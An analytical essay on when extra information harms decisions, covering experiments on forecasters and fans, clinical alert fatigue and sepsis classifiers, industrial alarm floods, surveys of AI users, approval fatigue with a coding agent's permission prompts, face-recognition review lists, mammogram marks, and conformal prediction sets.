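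People therefore seem to be fairly good at skipping facts they can see are irrelevant, but much worse at discounting facts that seem informative. If so, telling people that a page contains irrelevant facts will not help much. Telling them which facts to discount, or leaving those facts out, would be better. An experimenter could test this by showing fans the names with a warning that the names usually make predictions worse. If the fans still did worse, that would show that knowing about the problem is not enough to avoid it.

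### Order and complexity

Removing facts can help people find the important ones, and so can reordering them. In 2007 Ellen Peters and colleagues tested tables comparing hospitals, like those patients use to choose where to have treatment. Such tables can mix measures of the quality of care with other facts. People made better choices when they saw fewer facts or saw them in a better order. The benefit was greatest for people who were less able to understand and use numbers.

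A better choice here meant a hospital with better care. This standard is reasonable, though some patients may sensibly accept slightly worse care at a hospital near their family. By this standard, the fuller and less orderly tables did harm, since the same people could have chosen better with a simpler one.

The result for order suggests that people have difficulty partly because they don't find or recognise the important measures, which fits the view that they use only some of the cues and sometimes pick the wrong ones. The result also suggests that the same hospital table can serve less numerate patients, who can stop after the first few rows, and others, who can continue.

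As in the research on choice overload, an average can hide opposite effects, and it depends on who takes part. Suppose that extra rows lower the share of good choices from 60% to 45% among less numerate patients and raise it from 80% to 85% among the rest. If the two groups are equally large, the average falls from 70% to 65%. If only a quarter of the participants are less numerate, as could easily be the case in a sample of university students, the average stays at 75% and an experimenter would report no effect.

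Information can also be harmful when all of it is correct and relevant. In 2020 Min Zheng and colleagues tested diagrams that use arrows to show how one factor affects another. A diagram might show, for example, how diet and exercise affect weight. People who saw a diagram made worse decisions on familiar topics than people who did not, but people could use such diagrams to make good decisions on an unfamiliar topic.

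Limited working memory alone does not explain this difference, since a diagram about an unfamiliar topic should be at least as hard to understand. People may already have rules for everyday decisions, and the diagram may lead them to doubt or replace a rule that works. Or they may have to reconcile the diagram with what they already believe, which takes effort that newcomers don't need to make. In either case, the harm depends on what people know before they see the information. An experimenter who avoids familiar topics so that all participants start from the same point may therefore miss this harm.

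The basketball fans also made mistakes because the added fact led them to rely too much on what they already knew, whereas people shown the diagrams may have relied too little on their own knowledge. Background knowledge therefore doesn't reliably protect people from the effects of extra information, which may be one reason the results for experience in the accounting experiments are so mixed.

### More confident but no more accurate

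Extra facts can also change how sure people are of a decision. *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (Slovic, 1973), a talk to investment researchers, describes an experiment with eight expert handicappers, who predict horse races from the horses' past performances. From a list of 88 variables, each expert picked the 5 he would most like to have, then the 10, 20 and 40. He then predicted the same races with each amount of information. *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020) reproduces part of the talk, in which Slovic explains that the researchers used horse racing to study "the stresses caused by information overload" in a setting where experts combine a lot of figures.

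The experts' average accuracy was the same with 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables, while their confidence rose. *Additional information*, a chapter of an online text on decision making, gives some of the figures. Each race had ten horses, so a guess would pick the winner 10% of the time, and the experts picked it 17% of the time. With five variables they expected to be right 19% of the time, so they were well calibrated, meaning that their confidence nearly matched their accuracy. With 40 variables they expected to be right more than 30% of the time.

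As the eight experts received more variables, three became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same. The experiment shows no average gain in accuracy, but the numbers are too small to establish that the extra information harmed the three whose accuracy fell. There were 40 races, so an accuracy of 17% means about seven correct winners, and an expert who changed his mind about a few close races could gain or lose a couple of winners by luck.

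It also does not show that the other 35 variables contained useful information that the experts failed to use. The experts had chosen the most valuable ones first, so the rest may have added almost nothing. The extra variables clearly made the experts less consistent. With more information, they were more confident in their rankings but changed them more often when they judged a race a second time.

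Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, also found in three studies that confidence increased more than accuracy when people received more relevant information. The psychologist Art Markman describes one of the studies in *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011). People who knew a lot about college football predicted the winners of games from statistics, such as the average number of yards a team had gained, without seeing the teams' names. They predicted each game five times, starting with six statistics per team and receiving six more before each new prediction, until they had 30.

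| Task | Facts available | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of a horse race | 5 | 17% | 19% |
| | 10 | 17% | 24% |
| | 40 | 17% | over 30% |
| Winner of a football game | 6 | 63% | 68% |
| | 30 | 67% | 79% |

Accuracy in the football study rose from 63% to 67%, though Markman treats it as unchanged. Since a guess is right half the time, the fans' advantage over guessing rose from 13 to 17 percentage points. If this rise is not due to chance, the extra statistics helped somewhat, but less than the fans believed. Either way, the fans' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 5 points at the start and by 12 points at the end.

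Tsai and colleagues suggest that people overlook the limits on how much extra information they can use. A fan may correctly think that 30 statistics contain more evidence than six, but forget that nobody can combine 30 statistics perfectly. Markman adds that a longer list makes it easier to find facts that support a conclusion already reached. A fan who favours one team after six statistics will probably find several more points in its favour among the next 24, even if just as many favour the other team.

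In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave psychologists increasing amounts of information about a patient. According to *Additional information*, their accuracy soon stopped rising but their confidence kept growing.

### When overconfidence does harm

The handicappers named the winner just as often with 40 variables as with five, so unjustified confidence didn't make their picks worse. But it can still do harm, because people also use their confidence to decide whether to act, how much to risk and whether to ask for a second opinion.

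Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of three to one on the horse a handicapper has picked. A $1 bet then earns $3 if the horse wins, so it makes money on average only if the chance of winning is above 25%. With five variables, the handicapper puts the chance at 19% and refuses the bet, but with 40 he or she puts it at over 30% and accepts. The real chance is 17% in both cases, so the extra variables leave the pick no more or less accurate but lead the handicapper to accept a bet that loses an average of 32 cents.

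Slovic's data therefore show no harm to the choice of horse, but they imply harm to any decision that depends on how likely that horse is to win. The data on football fans imply the same harm, unless the fans' small gain in accuracy outweighs their poorer calibration. Neither experiment measured such decisions. Hall and colleagues did have fans bet money, but those fans also became less accurate, so their lower earnings do not show how much overconfidence alone would cost.

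### Why the accounting experiments differ

Extra information had no effect on confidence in most accounting experiments, including Simnett's, Keasey and Watson's, and Hirsch and Volnhals's. One of the few exceptions is the second of two experiments by Agnew and Szykman, who varied the investment options in a retirement plan.

The design of the experiments may explain part of the difference. Slovic's handicappers and the football fans judged the same race or game several times, with more information each time. Someone who has just given a confidence of 68% and then receives six more statistics may feel that their next answer should be higher. Hirsch and Volnhals instead gave different amounts of information to separate groups. People who see only one amount cannot compare it with a shorter version, so they may report how confident they usually feel. This design is also closer to ordinary work,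 since a loan officer normally judges an application once, with the whole file available.

But this can't be the whole explanation. Hall and colleagues gave the team names to only half of the fans in their experiments, and those fans were more confident than the others. What people think of the added facts may also matter. The handicappers had picked the variables themselves, and the fans believed the names helped them. The participants in Iselin's 1993 experiment thought they had received more irrelevant data, and had little reason to feel surer.

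Tetlock and Boettger found that added facts could even lower confidence. In the grade task, people who received irrelevant or contradictory facts as well as useful ones rated their confidence at an average of 3.99, compared with 5.13 for people whose facts were all useful and agreed. This supports the idea that people become more confident when the added facts seem relevant and agree with one another, not just because there are more of them. A direct test would be to give handicappers 35 extra variables chosen by someone else and see whether their confidence still rose.

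Researchers have also measured confidence in different ways, which can affect the result. Simnett asked people for the probability that they were right, which can be compared directly with how often they were right. Agnew and Szykman included confidence as one item in a general satisfaction score, and Snowball asked for a range that should contain the answer. In a 1986 experiment in which people predicted quantities by giving such ranges, more information reduced overconfidence. As people learned more, they gave wider ranges and more accurate predictions. People who have to state a lowest and a highest plausible value may think harder about facts that don't fit their first guess than people who only rate how sure they feel.

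Extra cues can also worsen calibration without raising confidence. In Hirsch and Volnhals's experiment, people with too many cues were less accurate than people with the best number of cues, but no less confident, so their confidence was further from their accuracy. The few accounting studies that examined calibration found that it either did not change significantly or declined as people received more cues.

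## Evidence from hospitals, accident reports and workplace surveys

In most of the experiments, people had one page to read and one decision to make. Doctors and plant operators also have to notice that something is wrong while they are busy with other things. Studies of real work reflect this better, but researchers can rarely choose how much information each person gets. They also tend to record whether people responded to an alert or how tired they felt, rather than whether they decided well.

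### Filtering an intensive-care record

Ahmed and colleagues ran one of the few hospital studies that resemble a laboratory experiment. In 2011 they asked 20 intensive-care doctors to review the records of patients they described as actively bleeding, and to answer clinical questions about them, using either the standard electronic record or a new display. The standard record held a median of 1,008 data points per patient. The new display held 102, which its designers had chosen as the most valuable and grouped by body system.

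The doctors made a median of 2 errors with the standard record and 0.5 with the new display. They were also faster with the display, taking 93 seconds instead of 145 for the first patient and 54 instead of 112 for the fourth, and they rated the work as less demanding.

This is harm in the strict sense, since doctors with ten times as much data gave worse answers. But the designers changed the arrangement of the data as well as the amount, and Peters's tables of hospitals showed that a better order can help even when nothing is left out. The errors were also in finding and understanding facts, and the doctors did not treat anyone. Bleeding is a common problem that designers of an intensive-care display could foresee. A patient with a rare drug reaction might need one of the 900 facts that the display omits, and an experiment on bleeding can't measure that risk.

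A later trial tested a display of this kind on real wards. *The Impact of Visualization Dashboards on Quality of Care and Clinician Satisfaction* reports that Pickering and colleagues introduced a Mayo Clinic viewer to groups of users in random order and found in 2015 that users spent less time gathering data before their rounds. The time saved is useful, but it does not show that they made fewer mistakes. *Investigation of Information Overload in Electronic Health Records*, a 2025 plan for an eye-tracking study of doctors, states that the link between overload from records and patient safety is still "not understood".

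### Why doctors ignore alerts

Hospital software also interrupts doctors with alerts, for example when a new prescription may interact with a drug the patient already takes. Doctors override, or dismiss, most of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites override rates of 49% to 96% from a 2006 review. In the 2017 study's own data, from a network of clinics in and around New York between 2010 and 2013, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. These figures are old and vary a lot between systems, so they are a poor guide to the rate in any particular hospital today.

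People usually blame alert fatigue, meaning that clinicians respond less as alerts become more frequent or more often false. Ancker and colleagues compared two explanations of it. The first is overload, in which clinicians get so many alerts, on top of complicated work, that they can't pick out the useful ones. The second is desensitization, in which clinicians respond less and less to an alert as they get used to it. A hospital should send fewer useless alerts if the problem is overload, but it could change how an old alert looks if the problem is desensitization.

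The researchers used the records of 112 clinicians, who had received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, and the rate fell by 30% for each additional reminder. It also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits per year made no difference.

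If the reminders really cause these differences, the loss is large enough to produce an inverted U. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.60 per visit. With four reminders, the rate falls to 14%, or 0.56 accepted per visit, and with six it falls to 7%, or 0.41. Beyond about three reminders per visit, close to the median of 3.2 in these clinics, each added reminder would lower the total number the clinician accepts.

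But clinicians may get more reminders because they dismiss them. A dismissed reminder can come back the next time someone opens the patient's record, so clinicians who dislike reminders will collect more of them, and more repeats. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode later copies for that patient 88% of the time, compared with 52% if they had accepted the first. Clinicians who had made up their minds about the patient would be expected to do this whether or not they were overloaded. The workload finding is also weaker than it looks, because a part-time doctor with few visits per year may still have very crowded days.

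The test of desensitization used six reminders that the clinics introduced during the study. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder, and by late in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. This is weak evidence against desensitization, because the clinicians already received more than 4,000 reminders a year and may have learned to disregard reminders in general before the new ones arrived. A different study, by Embi and Leonard, found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

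Other evidence for overload is mixed too. The 2006 review found no relation across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode. At one children's hospital, pharmacists' overrides fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts, but the rate can fall this much even if pharmacists respond to the remaining alerts exactly as before. For example, if pharmacists accept 70 of 1,000 alerts, they override 93%. If the hospital then removes 500 alerts that nobody accepted, pharmacists still accept 70, but they now override 86% of the remaining 500.

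A randomised trial by Baseman and colleagues gives clearer evidence that message volume affects memory. They sent health workers public health messages by email, fax or text, and each additional message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. In the most relevant study of decisions, experts read patients' charts and judged which alerts doctors had been wrong to override. The only factor associated with these mistaken overrides was the number of unimportant alerts that had arrived at the same time. Mistaken overrides are more relevant to overload than the overall override rate, which also counts alerts that doctors were right to override.

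### The arithmetic of false alerts

A high override rate can be sensible. Suppose a classifier monitors 1,000 patients for an illness that 2% of them have. It flags 90% of the ill patients (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alert | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alerts are true, or 16%. In general, if p is the share of patients who are ill, the share of alerts that are true is

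p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)].

The result is low because healthy patients far outnumber ill ones. If 20% of the patients were ill, 69% of the same classifier's alerts would be true.

A doctor who could always tell true alerts from false ones would dismiss 98 of the 116, an override rate of 84%. Another doctor might respond to alerts at random, about as often as alerts are true. Psychologists call this probability matching, and Ancker and colleagues mention it as a possible explanation of overrides. The second doctor would also dismiss 84% of alerts but would respond to only about 3 of the 18 ill patients. So you can't tell from the override rate alone whether alerts are overwhelming doctors or doctors are sorting them well.

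Whether doctors can reasonably dismiss alerts without looking depends on how long each check takes and what it achieves. If each check takes ten minutes, the 116 checks take about 19 hours and find 18 ill patients, which is 64 minutes per patient found. Most hospitals would readily accept that for a dangerous illness. But the doctors may already be treating 12 of the 18. In that case they learn nothing from the alerts for those 12, and the other 104 lead to only 6 new patients, at almost three hours each. A doctor with a full ward could reasonably decide that those hours would do more good elsewhere.

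Such a doctor has understood the alerts correctly and judged them not worth the time. Overload would instead mean that the false alerts had made the doctor worse at recognising the true ones, or had taken time from other patients who needed it more. A hospital can have both problems, and sending fewer false alerts would help with either. But making alerts more noticeable will not help if they only repeat what doctors know.

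### Sepsis classifiers in use

Hospitals have used classifiers of this kind for years to detect sepsis, a reaction to infection that can be fatal if treatment is delayed. The best-known is the Epic Sepsis Model, part of a widely used American record system. Researchers in Michigan tested the first version on about 38,000 hospital stays from 2018–19 and published the results in 2021. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it flagged 18% of all patients. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* adds that only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff had to check eight patients to find one case.

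Doctors already suspected sepsis in many of the patients the model did catch. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before patients were tested or treated for sepsis. Part of its apparent accuracy came from the doctors' own orders, and an alert that follows from a doctor's suspicion gives that doctor little reason to act.

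It is therefore unsurprising that staff ignored many of its alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of them in 2023. The health system appears to be Yale, because AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* gives the same percentage for Yale, where the model produced over 140,000 alerts in the first ten months of that year. AgileMD sells the tool that Yale adopted instead, and reports that nurses complete the required checks for over 90% of the patients the new tool identifies. Yale also gave nurses a set procedure and tracked whether they followed it, so the improvement may be due as much to the procedure as to the tool. The 13% is close to the share of true alerts in Michigan, but nobody has shown that the alerts staff acknowledged were the true ones.

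Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems that were already using it. Depending on the health system, patients who went on to develop sepsis scored higher than patients who didn't in 82% to 92% of comparisons. The new version did better than the old one at all four systems, and it did almost as well when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those signs. Doctors can therefore learn something new from these alerts, which makes ignoring them harder to defend.

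Most of them are still false. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, where it ran without showing doctors its scores. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the stays, and the results were close to those of the invented classifier.

| Classifier and setting | Patients with sepsis | Share of them flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis | False alerts per true one |
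|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 2% | 90% | 16% | 5.4 |
| First Epic version, Michigan | 7% | 33% | 12% | about 7 |
| Second version, Wong and colleagues | 1.8–6.4% | 60% (set by the researchers) | 13–26% | about 3 to 7 |
| Second version, Tuttle and colleagues | 3.3% | 62% | 14.5% | about 6 |

These figures count each patient once, which makes the burden look lighter than it is. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and one patient can set off many alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues instead took the latest score each hour, only 4% of the high scores were followed by sepsis within eight hours, which is 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues found a similar burden of 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. At ten minutes per check, 25 alerts would take more than four hours, although a nurse who has just checked a patient would need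 less time to check again.

One way to reduce the number of alerts is to mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour pause would cut the number substantially, though it would not make the remaining alerts more accurate. In an hourly analysis by Tuttle and colleagues, muting lowered the chance that the model ranked a patient who was about to develop sepsis above one who wasn't from 62% to 53%, barely better than guessing. They suggest this is probably because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early on. If that happens at 8 a.m. and the patient's condition becomes critical at 2 p.m., the alerts are still muted. Hospitals can therefore lose useful information by cutting alerts, so a rule for removing them needs testing as much as the alerts do.

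Neither study measured whether patients did better, and few studies do. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, covered 11 studies of sepsis alerts based on machine learning, but only three of them examined care or patient outcomes after hospitals began using the alerts. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the group with alerts received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. The other two reported better patient outcomes but were not randomised. So alerts can improve treatment even though most sepsis alerts are false.

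Alert rates also differ widely between hospitals. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* (2026), 34% of 1,922 children set off a sepsis alert on admission. Doctors suspected sepsis in only 35 of the children who had no alert, so this system erred strongly on the side of caution.

Clinicians' accounts suggest that the relevance and timing of alerts matter at least as much as their number. One participant interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) complained of alerts that appear when a doctor opens a patient's chart to do something else, but wanted a new alert for when all of a patient's blood tests were back. Some participants felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A hospital that measured only fatigue could therefore conclude that its alerts were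 working when clinicians were ignoring them completely.

### Alarms in two accidents

Accident reports describe what happens when alarms arrive much faster than people can deal with them. The most famous case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. Later that year, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the investigators, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind.

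The alarms were only one of several causes. A light on the panel showed that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They had also learned to worry about having too much water in the system. When the water level rose, they thought this was happening and cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission judged that the reactor's core would have escaped damage if they had left the cooling on, even with the valve stuck open. The emergency procedures were also confusing. An engineer at the company that supplied the reactor had warned 13 months earlier that operators elsewhere had made the same mistake, but no new instructions followed.

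A quieter control room probably would not have been enough to prevent the accident, because the operators did have several important facts. Within 40 minutes they knew that a sump under the reactor building held more than six feet of water, and they switched off the pumps there because they didn't know where the water was coming from. They saw that the pipe below the valve was hot, but it often was, and they thought the heat was left over from when the valve had opened. The Commission blamed these errors of interpretation largely on training.

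The operators also had too little information of some kinds. Several instruments went off their scales, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The Commission noted that the panel displayed pressure and temperature but did not directly show that the combination meant the water was turning into steam. Adding a reading that showed this could have helped the operators more than removing fifty alarms.

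The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 followed a similar pattern. A valve was shut but the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel that couldn't drain. Investigators counted 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds, for two operators to handle. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, concludes in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also lists poor maintenance, a plant change that nobody had assessed for safety, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

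No one could properly consider 275 alarms in 11 minutes, so the operators were certainly overloaded if overload means a shortage of time. How much this contributed to the explosion is much harder to establish. In both accidents, operators started from a false reading of a valve's position, which would have misled them even without the alarms.

Reports like these also cover only the cases that went wrong. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 serious faults at industrial plants, 900 set off more than 100 alarms (a flood) and 100 set off fewer. If 1% of each group end in an accident, nine accidents will involve a flood and one will not. Someone who reads only the ten accident reports will find a flood in 90% of them and may well blame it, although the risk was the same without one. Researchers would also need to know how many faults with a flood ended safely to see whether floods add to the risk.

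Even that comparison could mislead, because worse faults set off more alarms and are also harder to control. Investigators also know which alarms mattered, so the rest look more like clutter to them than they would have to someone who did not yet know what was wrong. A fairer test would run the same fault in a training simulator, showing some crews every alarm and others only the most important ones.

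Three Mile Island can be compared with one similar incident that ended well. In 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also interfered with the emergency cooling. There were no serious consequences because the plant was running at only 9% of full power and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. Crews at both plants misread a rising water level in the same way, which supports the finding about training and procedures. The alarms at Three Mile Island may still have contributed, but the comparison makes them look less like the main cause.

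### Surveys of people who use AI at work

The newest evidence on overload at work comes from people who supervise AI systems. Researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. The magazine *Harvard Business Review* published the original article, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*. BCG's article of the same title (2026) adds that the workers were at large companies. In March 2026 many news outlets reported that AI was giving workers "brain fry", and some wrongly called the research a Harvard study.

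The article defines AI brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it. The people most at risk used several tools or oversaw several AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence). ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives rates by occupation, ranging from 26% in marketing to about 9% among managers, with software development at 18%. Participants described a "buzzing" feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

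Like the earlier questionnaires on felt overload, the survey does not measure decision quality. Workers reported their own errors, and nobody checked their work. Tiredness may affect how many mistakes people notice, so a change in reported errors may not reflect a change in actual errors. The definition of the symptom also assumes that workers exceeded their capacity, which a study of overload would need to prove. A worker can say whether they felt exhausted after a day with four AI agents, but not whether the cause was the amount of information, the pace of the work or the frustration of correcting bad output.

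Particle.news' *Harvard Study Finds 'AI Brain Fry' Affecting 14% of Heavy AI Users*, a summary on a news aggregator, gives two further results. Workers whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight reported 19% more information overload, and perceived productivity rose with up to three AI tools and fell with more. The second result looks like an inverted U, but it relies on people's opinions of their own output and compares different people who use different numbers of tools. Julie Bedard, one of the authors, told Axios that the problem was appearing among workers whom others saw as very high performers. If companies give these people the hardest jobs as well as the most tools, they could be more tired, and feel less productive, for reasons other than the number of tools.

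### Approving what an AI agent does

The makers of AI agents have records of what users do, which avoids some of the problems with surveys. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were approving 97% of these requests by August 2026, but that they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

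An approval rate of 97% is as hard to interpret as an override rate of 84%. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a user who reads each one carefully and rejects the other three will have the same approval rate as one who approves almost everything without reading. The lower approval rate for plans suggests that people look harder when more seems to be at stake, but users can also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, which is rarely a reason to refuse a routine command.

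Many users have also reduced the number of permission requests they see. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off. The adaptive theory of Payne and colleagues would predict this for a task that takes effort and seldom seems to matter. Unlike a doctor who dismisses alerts one at a time, a user who turns off the requests cannot notice a dangerous one.

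Judging whether people approve the wrong things requires knowing which commands are dangerous. Anthropic commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most requests with its own classifier, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Still, the test suggests that much of the 97% reflects habit. The fall over a session is consistent with tiredness, but also with learning, since a tester who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

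## Experiments on how many classifier outputs people can use

A classifier usually computes far more than it shows. For example, face recognition software scores every photograph in its database, and its designers decide whether the user sees the best match, the best eight or the best hundred. Researchers can therefore vary the amount of output without changing the classifier, much as accounting researchers varied the number of financial ratios. But classifier outputs are usually ranked, so each extra one is less likely to be right than the one before.

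### Lists of lookalike faces

Passport offices use face recognition to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. In Australia, according to *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018), software compares each new photograph with those on file and lists the closest matches. A staff member then checks whether any of them shows the applicant.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people can find a passport applicant in lists of eight faces. Half of the lists included an older passport photograph of the applicant.

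| Group | People | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport officers who check lists among other duties | 24 | 48.1% |
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have been right on 50% of the lists, slightly more often than the ordinary officers, but would never have identified anyone. Officers with more years in the job did no better than newer ones. The examiners did better mainly because they picked the wrong face less often, but there were only seven of them, and they may have been good at recognizing faces before their training.

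In an earlier experiment with ten faces, people made errors on only 30% of the lists. The photographs in that experiment were taken minutes apart instead of years, which made the task easier. But White and colleagues also suggest that software that searches millions of photographs finds strangers who look more like the applicant than any a researcher could find by hand. A more thorough search can therefore make the person's task harder, even if the list stays the same length.

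Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, varied the number of faces on the list that reviewers checked. With 100 faces, both experienced and inexperienced reviewers raised more false alarms, found fewer of the true matches, took longer and felt less confident.

Some of the extra false alarms could occur even if reviewers judged each face just as accurately. If a reviewer has a 1% chance of mistaking any given stranger for the applicant, the chance of at least one such mistake is 8% with 8 faces and 63% with 100. Russo raised a similar objection to the experiments on brands, but it matters less here because a passport office that shows the extra faces gets the extra errors whatever their cause.

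The office also has to count the matches that a short list leaves out. In a benchmark test that White and colleagues cite, the software put a true match among its top eight results about 90% of the time. Suppose a list of 100 would raise this to 97%, and reviewers find 60% of the matches on short lists. With the short list, they would then find 54% of all matches. To do as well with the long list, they would have to find at least 56% of the matches on it, and they would also face more false alarms.

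Heyer and colleagues found that reviewers reached their accurate answers quickly, and guessed, often wrongly, when their search failed. If they are right, requiring reviewers to pass a list to a specialist when no face stands out might prevent many of the errors. Reviewers also became less confident when they saw more faces, whereas Slovic's handicappers became more confident with more data. Extra statistics can seem to support a choice already made, but each extra face is an alternative to it.

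### Marks on mammograms

Radiologists had a related problem with early software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. Most of the marks were false. In 2001 Bin Zheng and colleagues asked seven radiologists to read the same images without marks and with marks at four levels of accuracy. The software marked either 90% or 50% of the real abnormalities and made an average of either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image, which is two or eight per standard four-image examination.

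The most accurate marks improved the radiologists' performance. As the marks became less accurate, the radiologists also became less accurate and overlooked more abnormalities in places the software had left unmarked. Poor marks may have drawn their attention away from the rest of the image, much as team names drew basketball fans' attention away from the statistics. But the less accurate sets of marks left out more abnormalities as well as including more false marks, so the false marks may not account for all the abnormalities the radiologists overlooked.

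That software is long obsolete, and screening programmes have since tested using AI to set how many people read each examination. In Sweden's MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had their examinations read either by two radiologists, as usual, or by one or two depending on an AI risk score. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the examinations and two read only those with the highest scores. Radiologists in that group did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Cancers that came to light between screenings, reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the AI group was no worse by the standard the trial had set.

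This is strong evidence for sorting cases, but it provides little evidence about overload. The reduction in workload came mostly from dropping the second reader, and each radiologist still had to look at the whole examination. The software also showed radiologists its risk score and marked suspicious spots on high-risk examinations, so they had more information than usual about the women most likely to have cancer.

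### How to build a prediction set

A list of fixed length is too long for easy cases and may be too short for hard ones. A prediction set can vary in length, and the most common way to build one is conformal prediction. It works as follows:

1. Choose how often the set should contain the right answer, for example 95% of the time. This is its coverage.
2. Collect cases with known answers that the classifier did not see in training. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. If it gave the right diagnosis 80%, the score is 0.2.
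3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. With n cases, the cut-off is the score in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, it is the 95th lowest.
4. For a new case, score every possible answer in the same way, and put all those at or below the cut-off in the set.

If the cut-off is 0.90, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 10%. For a breathless patient, the classifier might give pneumonia 55%, heart failure 30%, asthma 12% and a blood clot in the lung 3%. The set then contains the first three. If it gives pneumonia 96%, the set contains only pneumonia.

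The method works because the score of a new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any position among the 100 scores, as long as the new patient comes from the same population as the old ones. The score therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate, though a poor classifier will tend to need longer sets to reach the same coverage. It fails if the patient population changes, for example because of a new epidemic.

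Coverage is the chance that the set contains the right answer, but the doctor usually has to choose one answer. If the doctor always chooses from the set, the chance of being right is the coverage multiplied by the chance of picking the right answer when the set contains it.

| Set | Guesses within the set | Recognises the right answer half the time, otherwise guesses | Always recognises the right answer |
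|---|---|---|---|
| 2 answers, 95% coverage | 47.5% | 71% | 95% |
| 10 answers, 95% coverage | 9.5% | 52% | 95% |
| 4 answers, 99% coverage | 24.8% | 62% | 99% |

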